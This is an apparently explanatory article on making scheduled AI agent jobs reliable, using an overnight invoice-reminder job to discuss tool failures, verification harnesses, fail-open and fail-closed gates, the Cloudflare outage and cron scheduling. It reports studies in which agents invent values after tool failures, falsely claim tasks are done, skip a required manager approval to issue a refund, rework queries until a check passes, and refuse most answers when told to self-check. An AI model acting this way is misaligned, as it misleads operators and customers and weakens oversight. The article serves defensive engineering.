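*When Tools Lie* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics. When tools returned corrupted results, accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Claude Haiku and to 81.5% for the more capable Claude Sonnet. Each of the lower figures comes from fewer than 30 trials, so chance could explain the gap between the models.

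### What a tool should return

Changing what a tool returns is often easier than making the model more suspicious. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and had the tool return nothing usable. With a prompt like those businesses use, the model gave a dishonest answer in 14.1% of 688 cases. It either stated a value the tool's reply didn't support or invented a reason for refusing.

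The model never did this when the reply carried the status "error". When the status was "ok", the rate was 45.3% if the value was redacted, 23.3% if garbled characters replaced it, and 3.5% if the reply was cut off before it. Some of the answers in the first two cases merely repeated the placeholder as if it were the value.

The two studies truncated different things, so that last figure is consistent with the danger of truncated data. Sethi and colleagues removed the single value the model needed, which made its absence obvious, while Kaynar and colleagues left enough rows to calculate a believable total. Truncation is most dangerous when the remaining data could be mistaken for a complete answer.

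Sethi and colleagues also checked the prompts of nine popular toolkits for building agents and found that none told the model what to do when a tool fails. When they added an instruction to start every answer with a line marking the retrieval as OK or FAILED, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Ordinary code in the harness can read that line and act on it. But every tool reply in the test was unusable, so the result doesn't show how often the instruction would make a model reject good data. The instruction is also unlikely to help when a tool returns only half a table, because a model that hasn't noticed the missing rows would presumably write OK.

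A tool should therefore return a row count with its data when it can supply what the agent asked for, and an explicit error when it cannot, never partial data that looks whole. In the invoice job, the search would return the invoices, the number returned, and the total number of matches in the database. If those numbers were 20 and 40, the harness would withhold the list and give the model an error such as "incomplete result: 20 of 40 invoices". Sethi and colleagues propose this kind of conversion from partial data to an error as future work. In the test that varied only the payload, fabrication was less than half as common with a denial as with partial data, which gives some idea of the benefit.

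The total has to be taken before any rows could have gone missing. If the English health agency had counted the cases in templates that were already full, it would have found 1,400 out of 1,400 and no sign of a problem. A row count also can't be used to detect that a file is a month old or that its values are wrong.

Some work can safely go ahead with incomplete data, provided everyone knows it is incomplete. Each of the 20 reminders would go to a customer who really owed money, but the total debt in the morning summary would be wrong. If the harness has the count, it can let the emails go out and hold back the total.

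## Why a report of success is weak evidence, and what to check instead

Suppose the invoice search returns all 40 invoices with the correct count. In the morning, the operator sees a green mark in the run history and a summary from the agent, but she still can't tell whether 40 customers got a reminder. The mark and the summary could mean any of four things.

| What "success" could mean | Where the evidence comes from | What could still have gone wrong |
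|---|---|---|
| The run started | The scheduler | The session crashed a minute later |
| The session ended without an infrastructure error | The scheduler | The agent had no mail tool and gave up |
| The agent says the task is done | The agent's final message | The mail server refused the emails and the agent reported them as sent |
| The intended change exists | The mail server and the accounting system | The emails went out, but nobody checked the amounts in them |

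A successful status in Anthropic's run history covers only the first two, and users have to read the transcript to check the rest. Few people will do that every morning for a job they set up to save time, and many will rely on the agent's summary instead.

### How often agents wrongly report success

A false success is an agent's claim that a task is complete when the state of the system shows it is not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how common this is in 9,876 recorded runs of tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle airline, retail and telecom requests from a simulated customer. The agents used models from eight families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, so its result doesn't depend on what the agent said.

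Of these runs, 1,730 failed. Advani used the wording of the agent's last message to separate failures where the agent claimed it had completed the action from those where it admitted it could not. About a fifth of the failures fit neither group. A human check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them.

In airline and retail, 45 to 48% of failures were false successes, or about 10% of all runs, since most runs succeeded. In telecom, false successes made up 3% of failures and 0.4% of all runs, possibly because the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because only one domain worked this way and it had 15 false successes. The invoice job has no customer in the conversation, so airline and retail are the closer comparison.

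The rate also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model's written reasoning tended to include reasons why an action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

Advani then looked at AppWorld, where agents write code to handle tasks in email, shopping and payment apps. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a status field, so nobody has to interpret their wording. The agent had recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all from 2023 or 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to late-2026 models.

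That count leaves out two agent designs that wrote "success" all 2,602 times they finished and never wrote "fail". Their status field shows only that the agent reached the end.

These rates determine how much a report of success lowers the chance that a run failed. Suppose the invoice job fails on 5% of nights, always reports success when it succeeds, and also reports success on 45% of the nights when it fails. After a report of success, the chance that the run failed is (0.05 × 0.45) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.45), or 2.3%. The report only about halves the risk, and the job still reports success on about eight of the 18 or so nights it fails each year. At the AppWorld rate, the chance of failure after a report of success is 3.8%, only slightly below the original 5%. At the telecom rate it is 0.2%, and the operator could reasonably trust the report.

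### Failed runs that look finished

Newer models have the same problem in business software. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 models in ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test environment with 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and internal staff support. Every attempt starts with a fresh copy of the company's records. When the agent finishes, ordinary code compares the resulting records with the expected ones. In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a traveler asks for a quiet room and the agent says it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty.

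The researchers asked how many failures would look like successes to someone who could see only the conversation and the tool calls. Of 121,680 attempts by 12 of the models, 79,853 failed. In 67% of those failures, the agent marked the task as complete without asking a further question, had made at least one tool call that changes records, and got no explicit error from its last tool call.

Even if every successful attempt also met these conditions, at least 56% of the attempts that looked finished had failed. That share should be lower for the best models, since Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its attempts and these 12 models passed only 34%.

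Among the failed attempts, 78% left a wrong value in some field, 43% made a change the task did not call for, and 25% left out a required change, with many attempts having more than one of these faults. Checking only whether something happened would therefore miss many failures.

A tool error can end in a false report of success. In one case, an employee with read-only access to an admin panel asked for permission to make changes. The tool rejected the agent's request because he already had access to the panel. The agent should have removed the old permission and granted the new one, but instead it told him it had updated his access. Li and colleagues classed about 80% of failures as cases where the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup.

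A successful trial run is also weak evidence that a job will work on later nights. Each model attempted each of the 507 tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 tasks every time, failed 106 every time, and had mixed results on the other 160. GPT-5.4 had mixed results on 334. An operator who tries such a job once and sees it work may well schedule it. Upgrading the model may not help much either. According to Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 also passed 241 tasks on all 20 attempts.

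### Why a second model is a poor judge

Many developers have a second model read the transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five prompts each, and combined the judge's answer and stated confidence into a suspicion score for each run.

Advani evaluated the judges' suspicion scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. No judge got above 0.65. Even with the benchmark's own list of expected actions in the prompt, the best judge reached only 0.63.

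The judges seem to have taken confident language as evidence of success. They gave much lower suspicion scores to runs that ended with words such as "successfully" than to runs that ended with an admission of failure, whatever the actual outcome. A run that falsely reports success therefore ends with the kind of message that tended to receive a low suspicion score.

A much simpler program did better than the judges. It counts words and word pairs in the record of a run, and learns from runs labeled with their real outcomes which ones tend to go with false success. It reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. The labeled runs gave it an advantage over the judges, which relied on a general idea of what success looks like.

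This advantage is hard to carry over to a new job. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored at most about 0.69. It needed 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain to get back to between 0.79 and 0.83. The invoice company would have to catch at least 50 false successes before it could train the detector.

Advani also reports that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge when each flags the same share of runs. This comparison favors the classifier. The published precision and recall figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. Flagging a tenth of the runs could therefore catch every false success in the classifier's set, but fewer than a quarter of those in the judge's. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false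 successes, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.65 is better evidence.

On AppWorld, the classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54 at separating agents that wrote "success" from agents that wrote "fail", which the status field already shows. Every run in that comparison had failed, so the scores don't measure how well either method tells failed runs from successful ones. A judge that correctly recognized all the runs as failures, with equal confidence, would score 0.5.

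A classifier can still help someone choose which transcripts to read. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of the tau2-bench runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms. For a recurring job, checking the change it makes is a better option. A customer-service agent gets a different request each time, but the invoice job should produce the same kind of change every night, so the operator can write one check and use it on every run.

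### When ordinary code reports the success

The code around an agent can also produce a false report. Wu describes a weekly review job whose call to the model failed. A fallback script then filtered some lines of text and sent the leftover headings as if they were the review. The job's status file recorded `"llm": true`, meaning the model had done the work, because the code always wrote that value. The output looked plausible enough that nobody noticed for weeks.

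*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem at IBM during tests of a memory system for agents. One model rejected a setting in the harness's requests and returned an HTTP 400 (bad request) error, which the harness caught and discarded. Every task then failed after exactly one model call, but the run finished and its log looked plausible. A reader could have concluded that the model was bad at the tasks, when it had never attempted them.

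In the same project, a 50-task evaluation found that memory made no significant difference. The team discovered only later that part of the code had never saved any new memories, so the memory store had not changed since the start. They now require a minimum number of model calls per task and check that the store grows.

Checks like these catch empty runs, in which the job finishes without doing any work. For the invoice job, the harness could require at least one completed search and one send attempt for each reminder due.

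### Checking the invoice job's outcome

The harness should do the checking, because an agent that checks its own work also writes the report on the check. For the invoice job, this takes five steps:

1. Before the agent starts, the harness runs its own query and saves the expected change. Tonight that is 40 invoice numbers, each with an address and an amount. It also records the status of the run as "unknown", so that a crash can't leave an old "succeeded" in place.
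2. After the agent finishes, the harness reads the mail server's log and the notes in the accounting system to find out what happened. It doesn't use the agent's summary.
3. The harness compares the two lists invoice by invoice. It must find either a matching email or a reason for skipping the invoice that it can confirm, such as a payment that arrived at 2:05 a.m. For example, 38 emails and two late payments account for all 40. It also looks for emails to anyone who was not on the list.
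4. If no reminders are due, the job records "nothing to do" and the reason, such as "312 open invoices, none overdue". The harness confirms the reason with its own query. An empty result without a reason counts as a failure.
5. The harness changes the status to "succeeded" or "nothing to do" only if every check passes. If a check finds a discrepancy, the status becomes "failed". If a check can't finish, perhaps because the mail log is unavailable, the status stays "unknown".

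The comparison has to go invoice by invoice because totals can hide mistakes. If an agent emails one customer twice and skips another, the total is still 40 emails.

The steps borrow from ThinkingBox, which also defines the expected records before the run and compares them with the actual ones afterward. Microsoft advises against requiring a particular sequence of tool calls, since an agent may retry a search or look things up in a different order and still get the right result. A live job is harder to check than a benchmark because customers keep paying while it runs, so the harness has to accept confirmed reasons for skipping an invoice.

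### What these checks miss

Each check leaves a gap:

| Check | Example of what it misses |
|---|---|
| Expected list | The query leaves out a new sales region, so those customers are missing from the list as well |
| Mail server's log | The server accepts an email that later bounces or lands in a spam folder |
| Comparison by invoice | The address and amount are right, but the email gives an old bank account |
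| Confirmed "nothing to do" | A wrong date in the query makes every invoice look current |
| Minimum activity | The agent makes dozens of calls and achieves nothing |

Errors in the query are the hardest to catch because the harness and the agent may both rely on it. The monitor that recalculated totals from truncated rows had the same weakness. It helps to compare the result with a figure from another source, such as the total overdue debt in the finance department's monthly accounts. The harness can also compare tonight's count with the usual 40 and flag the run for human review if the count is zero. That would catch a sudden break, but not a list that shrinks by one customer a week.

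A check may also confirm a change that the agent should never have made. Microsoft describes a traveler who asked to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room. Company policy required a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model Qwen3.8-27B went ahead without approval, refunded money, closed the support ticket and told the traveler that the change was done. The report was true, and a check that looked only for the new room type would have passed. Similarly, the agent in the invoice job could send a reminder to a customer who disputes a bill and was promised no reminders, and a check could confirm that it was sent. To catch this error, someone has to think of the case in advance and exclude that customer from the expected list.

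A passing check can miss security problems. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) had seven agent frameworks write or repair Python code with security problems. In 170 of 1,030 valid runs (17%), the code passed the available functional tests, but the researchers confirmed that it was insecure. They call these silent failures, a narrower use of the term than Wu's.

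In one case, the original program built a command from outside input and ran it, so an attacker could insert other commands. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous step in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless input. Some of the frameworks had a second agent review the code, but these reviewers did not stop the confirmed cases either.

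All seven frameworks ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the 17% is weak evidence about current agents. The researchers also reviewed by hand only the code their automated security checks had flagged, so they may have missed other insecure code. But the weakness in the tests doesn't depend on the model. Nearly half of the confirmed failures were omissions, where the agent left out a protection the code needed, and a test of normal use doesn't reveal a missing protection.

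Some results have no database value to compare. ThinkingBox handles this by asking a model a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether the reply tells the traveler that a quiet room isn't guaranteed. Only 30 of its 507 tasks need such a question, and the model's answer can't override a failed comparison of the records. A job that writes a weekly digest needs more checking of this kind. Its harness can count the notes that went in and confirm that every source the digest mentions was among them, but a person still has to read the digest to judge whether the analysis makes sense.

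## What a job should do when a check fails or cannot run

A check can pass, fail or produce no answer. In the invoice job's bank check, a customer passes if they still owe money and fails if they have paid. If the bank login has expired, the result for all 40 customers is "unknown".

Whether a gate is fail-closed or fail-open depends on what the harness does with an unknown result. Programmers can make this choice by accident because they often write a check as a function that returns only true or false, with no value for "unknown". Suppose `has_paid` returns false on an error. When the bank feed goes down, the job treats all 40 customers as unpaid and emails them reminders. If the job used `still_owes` instead, and that function also returned false on an error, it would hold all 40 reminders.

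A separate "unknown" value forces the programmer to decide what the job should do when a check cannot run. It also lets the operator see afterward whether anything needs fixing. If the gate drops three customers because they have paid, nobody needs to do anything, but 40 unknown results mean that someone has to renew the login.

### Defaults in existing software

Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, lets users choose what happens when a check cannot be completed. Before it accepts a change, it can send the request to a separate checking program called an admission webhook. The documentation page *Dynamic Admission Control* describes two policies for a webhook that times out or returns an unrecognized error. `Fail` rejects the request, and `Ignore` lets it continue. The default policy is `Fail`, and the default timeout is 10 seconds.

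Kubernetes also counts the requests a webhook refused separately from those Kubernetes rejected because the call to the webhook failed. In the documentation's sample output, one webhook refused 13 requests and another timed out once, and only the one that timed out needs repair.

Gatekeeper, which enforces an organization's rules through such a webhook, uses `Ignore` by default. According to Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed*, the rules go unenforced while the webhook is down, and a later audit is expected to find any violations. This works if someone can still correct a violation when the audit finds it. An audit of the invoice job could find incorrect emails, but nobody could unsend them.

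The same page explains how a fail-closed gate can prevent its own repair. If an operator deletes every machine in a Kubernetes cluster, Gatekeeper stops too. Adding a machine then requires Gatekeeper's approval, but Gatekeeper needs a machine to run on. The operator can fix this by deleting the webhook's configuration, because Kubernetes doesn't send changes to that configuration to webhooks. The invoice job would have the same problem if its harness required fresh bank data before every tool call, including the call that renews the bank login.

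In Claude Code, an operator can build a gate as a hook, a program that runs at a set point, such as just before a tool call. Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 gives these outcomes for a script that runs before a tool call:

| What the script does | Default | With `onFailure` set to `"block"` |
|---|---|---|
| Exits with code 0 | Call goes ahead unless the script's output denies it | Same |
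| Exits with code 2 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Exits with any other code | Call usually goes ahead | Blocked |
| Cannot start, for example because the file is missing | Call usually goes ahead | Blocked |
| Runs past its time limit, 10 minutes by default | Call goes ahead under the normal permission rules | Blocked |

Programs conventionally exit with code 1 when they fail, but a Claude Code hook that does this reports an error and still lets the action through. A mistyped file path has the same effect. Claude Code puts a notice in the transcript, which is little use when a job runs overnight and nobody is reading it. A stricter setting blocks the action instead, but it requires version 2.1.295 or later. It has no effect on hooks that run when the agent tries to finish, because a block there sends the model back to work, and the model can't repair a hook that won't start.

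The guard in Wu's eight scripts with the missing import also let them continue after each crash. The syntax check didn't catch the mistake because it checked only the shell code, not the Python embedded in it. In another incident, a component couldn't find the file it needed for filtering, so it ran without a filter for five days. It logged this, but nobody read the log line.

### How to check a count that looks normal

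A gate that handles unknown results correctly can still miss a fault if the reply shows no sign of one. Dip and colleagues found that in 10 of 15 public research interfaces, a request with a slightly wrong filter name returned the unfiltered count with the usual success code. The chemical database ChEMBL returned a count of 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number. Six of the 14 interfaces they could test for page limits silently returned fewer records than requested, and three ignored a filter whose value contained a typo.

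The harness can detect many such errors by sending two extra queries. If *N* is the number of records that match a query, then for any two conditions A and B:

*N*(A and B) + *N*(A and not B) = *N*(A)

Suppose the accounting system holds 300 open invoices, 40 of them overdue.

| Query | Working system | System ignores the "overdue" filter | System uses the wrong date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and overdue | 40 | 300 | 90 |
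| Open and not overdue | 260 | 300 | 210 |
| Open | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Sum of the first two | 300, pass | 600, fail | 300, pass |

The last column shows an error the check misses. With the wrong date, the system calls 90 invoices overdue, but it still counts every invoice as either overdue or not overdue, so the two counts add up to the total. The check can also raise a false alarm. If 10 open invoices have no due date, a database may count them as neither overdue nor not overdue, and the sum is only 290. Dip and colleagues note that fields with missing values need a three-way version of the check, and that totals can change between queries.

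The SilentGuard system repeats the check for every condition in a query, so a query with three conditions needs six extra queries. If an interface publishes a list of valid filter names, SilentGuard also rejects any request that uses a name not on the list.

### Evidence, permission and enforcement

The researchers then tested what agents do with this information. They asked seven open-weight models how many of a catalog's 400 records met a set of two or three conditions, while the server mishandled the filters in one of six ways. The fault lasted for the whole run, so repeating a query gave the same wrong number.

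| What the harness did | Wrong answers under a fault |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% |
| Cautioned the agent that tools can be wrong and let it answer "cannot be determined", but ran no check | 73.3% |
| Blocked results that a second model found suspect, without running the check | 70.8% |
| Ran the check and warned the agent | 70.1% |
| Ran the check, warned the agent and let it answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
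| Gave the check's results to a second model and blocked what it found suspect | 6.1% |
| Ran the check and withheld any count that failed | 1.7% |

The agent needs evidence beyond the reply, because the reply contains no sign of the fault. Without the extra queries, neither a cautious prompt nor a second model that could block made much difference.

Evidence alone had little effect because the agents usually gave a number anyway. In an earlier version of the test, they reported the flagged count in 64.4% of the runs where they received a warning. They did register the warning. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it. A prompt that allowed the agents to give no number reduced wrong answers to 18.2%, but the rate ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. An operator who relied on this prompt could lose most of the protection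 by switching models.

Enforcement takes the decision away from the model. SilentGuard removes a failed count from the reply and accepts only answers from a query that passed. After rejecting two answers, it records that the count cannot be determined. Under this rule, no model gave more than 3.7% wrong answers, and the share of correct answers on fault-free tasks stayed at 84.9%.

Removing the failed count mattered. In a variant that rejected unverified answers but left the count visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong overall, and 24.8% were wrong for the worst model. In about half of these wrong answers, the agent kept changing its query until one passed the check, then reported its count, even though that query answered a different question.

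Stronger models also needed enforcement. Without a guard, GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in 89.4% of faulted runs, more than any of the open models. A warning cut this to 11.3%, but two other GPT-5.6 models still gave wrong answers more than half the time after a warning. When the harness withheld failed counts, none of the three gave wrong answers more than 1.4% of the time. Telling these models to run the check themselves reduced wrong answers to 4.5% on average. However, correct answers on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models mostly refused to answer.

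### What withholding costs

SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mainly by giving no answer. Under a fault, it reduced correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%. Dip and colleagues combined the faulted and fault-free results to estimate performance if a quarter of tasks had a fault. With SilentGuard, agents would answer 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. Without a guard, they would answer 90% of tasks, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong.

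Out of 100 tasks, the unguarded agents would get about 68 right and 22 wrong, and leave 10 unanswered. With SilentGuard, about 65 would be right, 2 wrong and 33 unanswered. The operator loses about three correct answers but avoids 20 wrong ones, which is worthwhile for most jobs.

The trade-off was worse when agents had to list the matching records and faced faults the researchers had not designed for. Wrong lists fell from 37.8% to 11.5%, but correct lists fell from 56.7% to 7.1%. In the counting tasks, the harness alone still passed wrong counts in 24.5% of cases with new faults, because some of these faults kept the sums consistent.

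Blocking a call can also help an agent find the right answer. In a test with nine real public interfaces, agents were given documentation with one wrong filter name. SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. Nearly all of this improvement came from rejecting unknown filter names. The error message listed the valid names, so the agent could often correct its request. A gate should return a specific reason when it blocks a call that the agent could fix.

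### When to withhold an action

Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, given what the harness knows. Let *H* be the cost of a wrong action and *B* the cost of blocking a correct one. Going ahead costs *pH* on average, and withholding costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Withholding is cheaper when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*)

Suppose delaying a correct reminder by a day costs the invoice company $1, and sending a wrong one costs $19 in staff time and goodwill. The threshold for *p* is then 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. Tonight the bank feed is down, so the gate can't run. On most nights it drops three of the 40 customers, so *p* is about 7.5% and the harness should hold the emails. Sending all 40 would cost 3 × $19 = $57 on average, while holding them would cost 37 × $1 = $37. If the gate usually dropped only one customer in 40, sending would cost $19 and holding would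 cost $39, so the harness should send the emails and tell the operator that it skipped the check.

The formula also explains why a harness might treat "fail" and "unknown" differently. When the gate finds a customer's payment in the bank feed, *p* is close to 1 and the harness should hold that email, almost regardless of the harm from delaying it. When the gate cannot run, *p* stays near its usual level, which may be below the threshold. But that level may underestimate *p* if the fault that stopped the check also damaged the data. For example, a crash halfway through an update could leave the bank feed unavailable and the invoice list out of date.

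For actions with severe consequences, the threshold is close to zero. If a payment to the wrong account costs $10,000 and a day's delay costs $10, the harness should withhold any payment with more than about a 0.1% chance of being wrong. When a check returns an unknown result, the chance of error will nearly always be higher than that, so the harness should withhold the payment.

Dip and colleagues calculate a similar break-even point from their results, comparing the harm of a wrong answer with the value of a correct one. For counts, SilentGuard does better than no guard once the harm is about a fifth of the value. For lists with unfamiliar faults, the harm has to be 1.9 times the value, because the unguarded agents were right more than half the time.

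The consequences are hard to estimate, and they change over time. Holding a reminder for one night does little harm, but if the company sends none for two months, it may have trouble paying its own bills. The operator should set a deadline for a person to review the decision to hold.

### The Cloudflare outage

On November 18, 2025, a problem with one file took many websites offline for about three hours. The websites used Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic. Cloudflare gives each request a bot score, which estimates whether a person or a program sent it. The software that calculates the scores reads a file of "features" that Cloudflare replaces every few minutes. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows, which increased the number of features in the file from about 60 to more than the software's limit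 of 200.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old proxy, the program that handles their traffic, to a new one when an error affected both. The new proxy had no code to handle the error, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. The old proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots blocked many real visitors. Other customers on the old proxy saw no effect.

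The new proxy is the better argument against failing closed. Its crash stopped traffic when the bot score was unavailable, although nobody had chosen that behavior, and blocking correct requests did far more harm than a few hours without bot detection would have done. The failure was also loud. An automated test detected it within minutes, but the team first suspected an attack and took about two hours to identify the file as the cause.

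The old proxy failed differently, by returning a bot score of zero. Cloudflare's real scores start at 1, and zero means that the software computed no score. But a rule that blocks every request with a score below 30, for example, also blocks requests with a score of zero. Customers could decide whether to admit visitors without a score by writing a separate condition for zero.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (May 2026) describes the changes the company made after this outage and another on December 5, 2025. When Cloudflare's software can't read a new configuration, it now keeps using the last good version where it can, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If no old version is usable, the software fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none. Cloudflare chose to fail open for bot detection. It also releases most configuration changes gradually and reverses them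 automatically if monitoring detects a problem, so a similar file should now affect only a small share of traffic.

### Options between going ahead and stopping

Using the last good value works well for information that changes slowly. If the invoice job can't load its email template, last week's version will probably do. Yesterday's bank payments are a poor substitute for today's, because the gate has to check the newest payments. Each saved copy should have an expiry date, and the morning summary should name any copy the job used. Otherwise the harness can use stale data without anyone noticing, as the agent did when it found an old export in a shared folder.

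The harness can also try to calculate the missing value another way, but this is risky. Dip and colleagues tested an automatic repair that recalculated a failed count from other queries. It recovered the correct count in 57.3% of runs with the faults it was built for. In 216 tests with new faults, it returned 102 wrong counts, compared with 53 for SilentGuard. It marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified.

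A read-only mode lets the agent keep searching for invoices and drafting emails while the harness blocks every tool call that would change something. Suppose the bank login has expired, so the harness holds 40 payment reminders at 2 a.m. At 9 a.m., an employee could check the bank account, delete the three reminders to customers who had paid, and release the other 37 with a delay of only seven hours. The job also needs a rule for when nobody responds. For emails to customers, the safer rule is to keep holding them and alert someone else.

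Sometimes only part of the work depends on the broken check. If card payments appear in the accounting system and only bank transfers need the feed, the job can still send reminders to customers who always pay by card.

A warning may be better than a block when a check often raises false alarms. SilentGuard withholds a value only if it estimates that the failed check raises false alarms at most 1% of the time. A check that has held on *n* good examples gets an estimated false alarm rate of 1/(*n* + 2), so it needs at least 98 good examples before it can block anything. A nightly job that produces one example per run would take more than three months to collect them. Checks based on logic, like the count check, can block from the first night.

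European law leaves much of this choice to the designer. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It lists "backup or fail-safe plans" as one way to achieve this, but does not require a system to stop when a check fails. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness. A job that only reminds businesses about unpaid invoices would not normally count. The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, so the date for a particular system may have changed and is worth checking.

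### Stopping and restarting

A job is easiest to stop before it has changed anything, so the invoice job should check the bank feed, the invoice count and the mail server before it sends the first email. Some faults will still appear partway through. If the mail server stops responding after 15 emails, the harness should record which 15 went out, which 24 it never tried, and which one it sent without getting a reply from the server. That one needs its own label because the customer may or may not have received it.

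The harness should save this record and the reason for stopping outside the agent's session. It should not try to undo the 15 emails, for example by having the agent write apologies, because a fault that interrupted the run doesn't mean those emails were wrong.

The harness can repeat a check before giving up. This is harmless when the call only reads the bank feed, but not when it sends an email. SilentGuard repeats a failed call once. Dip and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that sends every call twice and keeps the second result. When a fault affected only the first call, the simpler method completed 60.4% of tasks and SilentGuard completed 47.6%. When the fault lasted, the simpler method completed 27.0% and SilentGuard 24.4%. But the simpler method also repeated bookings, payments and messages an average of 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard. For the invoice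 job, it makes sense to retry a timeout two or three times, with a pause between attempts, but not to retry an expired login.

Retry code can itself cause silent failures. Wu describes a helper that the operators had added to fix a silent failure. It returned an error code to about twenty scripts that stopped at the first error, so they silently quit partway through.

When the fault is over, the harness should build a new list of reminders instead of releasing the old one, since some customers will have paid in the meantime. It should then remove customers who already got an email and rerun every check. The agent should not decide whether the job can resume, because it might find a query that passes the check while the fault remains.

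One successful check may not mean the fault is over. During the Cloudflare outage, the query that built the file ran every five minutes, and at first it produced a good file on some runs and a bad one on others. The network repeatedly recovered and failed again, which made the cause harder to find. The engineers stopped generating new files before they put a good one in place. An operator should find out why the bank feed failed before letting the job restart, or at least wait for several successful checks in a row.

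A restart can also overload other systems. After Cloudflare restored the file, a backlog of login attempts slowed its customer dashboard for most of an hour. After a week-long stop, the invoice job could have 280 reminders waiting. If the harness sends 10 and checks them against the mail log and the bank feed before releasing the rest, a failed repair will affect at most 10 customers.

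## How a scheduled run is missed or launched twice

The gates in the invoice job can't help if the job never starts, and they may not help if it starts twice. Two runs launched at 2 a.m. find the same 40 overdue invoices, and both can pass every check before either has sent an email.

### What a scheduler has to remember

Cron, the standard Unix scheduler, reads a list of commands and times, called a crontab, and starts each command at its scheduled time. It keeps no record of these launches, which Davidovič calls "fire-and-forget" in *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron*, a chapter about Google's internal scheduler. If the machine is off at 2 a.m., a run scheduled for then doesn't happen, and cron can't detect this later. A variant called anacron saves the time of each job's last launch in a file, so it can start missed jobs that are scheduled daily or less often.

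A scheduler can't start a job and record the launch in the same instant, so a crash between the two steps leaves the record wrong. If the scheduler writes the record first and crashes before the launch, the record shows a run that never happened, and the run is lost. If it launches the job first and crashes before writing the record, it finds no record of the run after it restarts and launches the job again. Engineers call the first order "at most once" and the second "at least once".

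A scheduler can narrow the problem by writing an "about to launch" note before it starts a job and a "launched" note afterward. If both notes exist, the scheduler launched the job, and if neither exists, it didn't. If only the first exists, the scheduler crashed before writing the second, and its record can't show whether the job had already started, so a person or program has to look for evidence outside the scheduler.

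### How Google's scheduler looks up a lost launch

Google runs three copies of its scheduler, called replicas, on different machines in a data center. One replica is the leader, and only the leader launches jobs. The replicas keep a shared record using Paxos, an algorithm that lets a group of machines agree on a sequence of entries as long as a majority of them can communicate. A launch takes three steps:

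1. At the scheduled time, the leader announces that it is about to launch the job and waits until a majority of replicas have recorded this.
2. The leader asks the data center's job-placement system to start the job, which may take several requests.
3. The leader records the end of the launch with a majority of replicas. This entry covers only the attempt, so the leader writes it even if the placement system was down.

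If the leader dies, the other replicas detect this within seconds and elect a new one in less than a minute. The new leader then looks for launches that have a recorded start but no recorded end. According to Davidovič, it can resolve them only if every request is safe to repeat or if it can find out whether the old leader's request went through.

The second way requires the replicas to agree on the name of each launch in advance. The name includes the scheduled time, so the invoice run might be called `invoice-reminders-2026-12-03-0200`. After a crash, the new leader checks the placement system for the agreed names and launches only the runs whose names are missing.

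Including the scheduled time in the name matters most for short, frequent jobs. Suppose a job runs every five minutes and takes ten seconds. The leader launches it and crashes, and the election takes unusually long, so the job finishes before the new leader checks on it. If the job's name were just "queue-check", the new leader couldn't distinguish this launch from the previous one and might launch the job again.

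An old leader can also cause a double launch if it keeps running after a network fault cuts it off from the other replicas. Google's leader therefore has to stop contacting the placement system as soon as it loses leadership. The lookup only works while the placement system still has a record of finished jobs.

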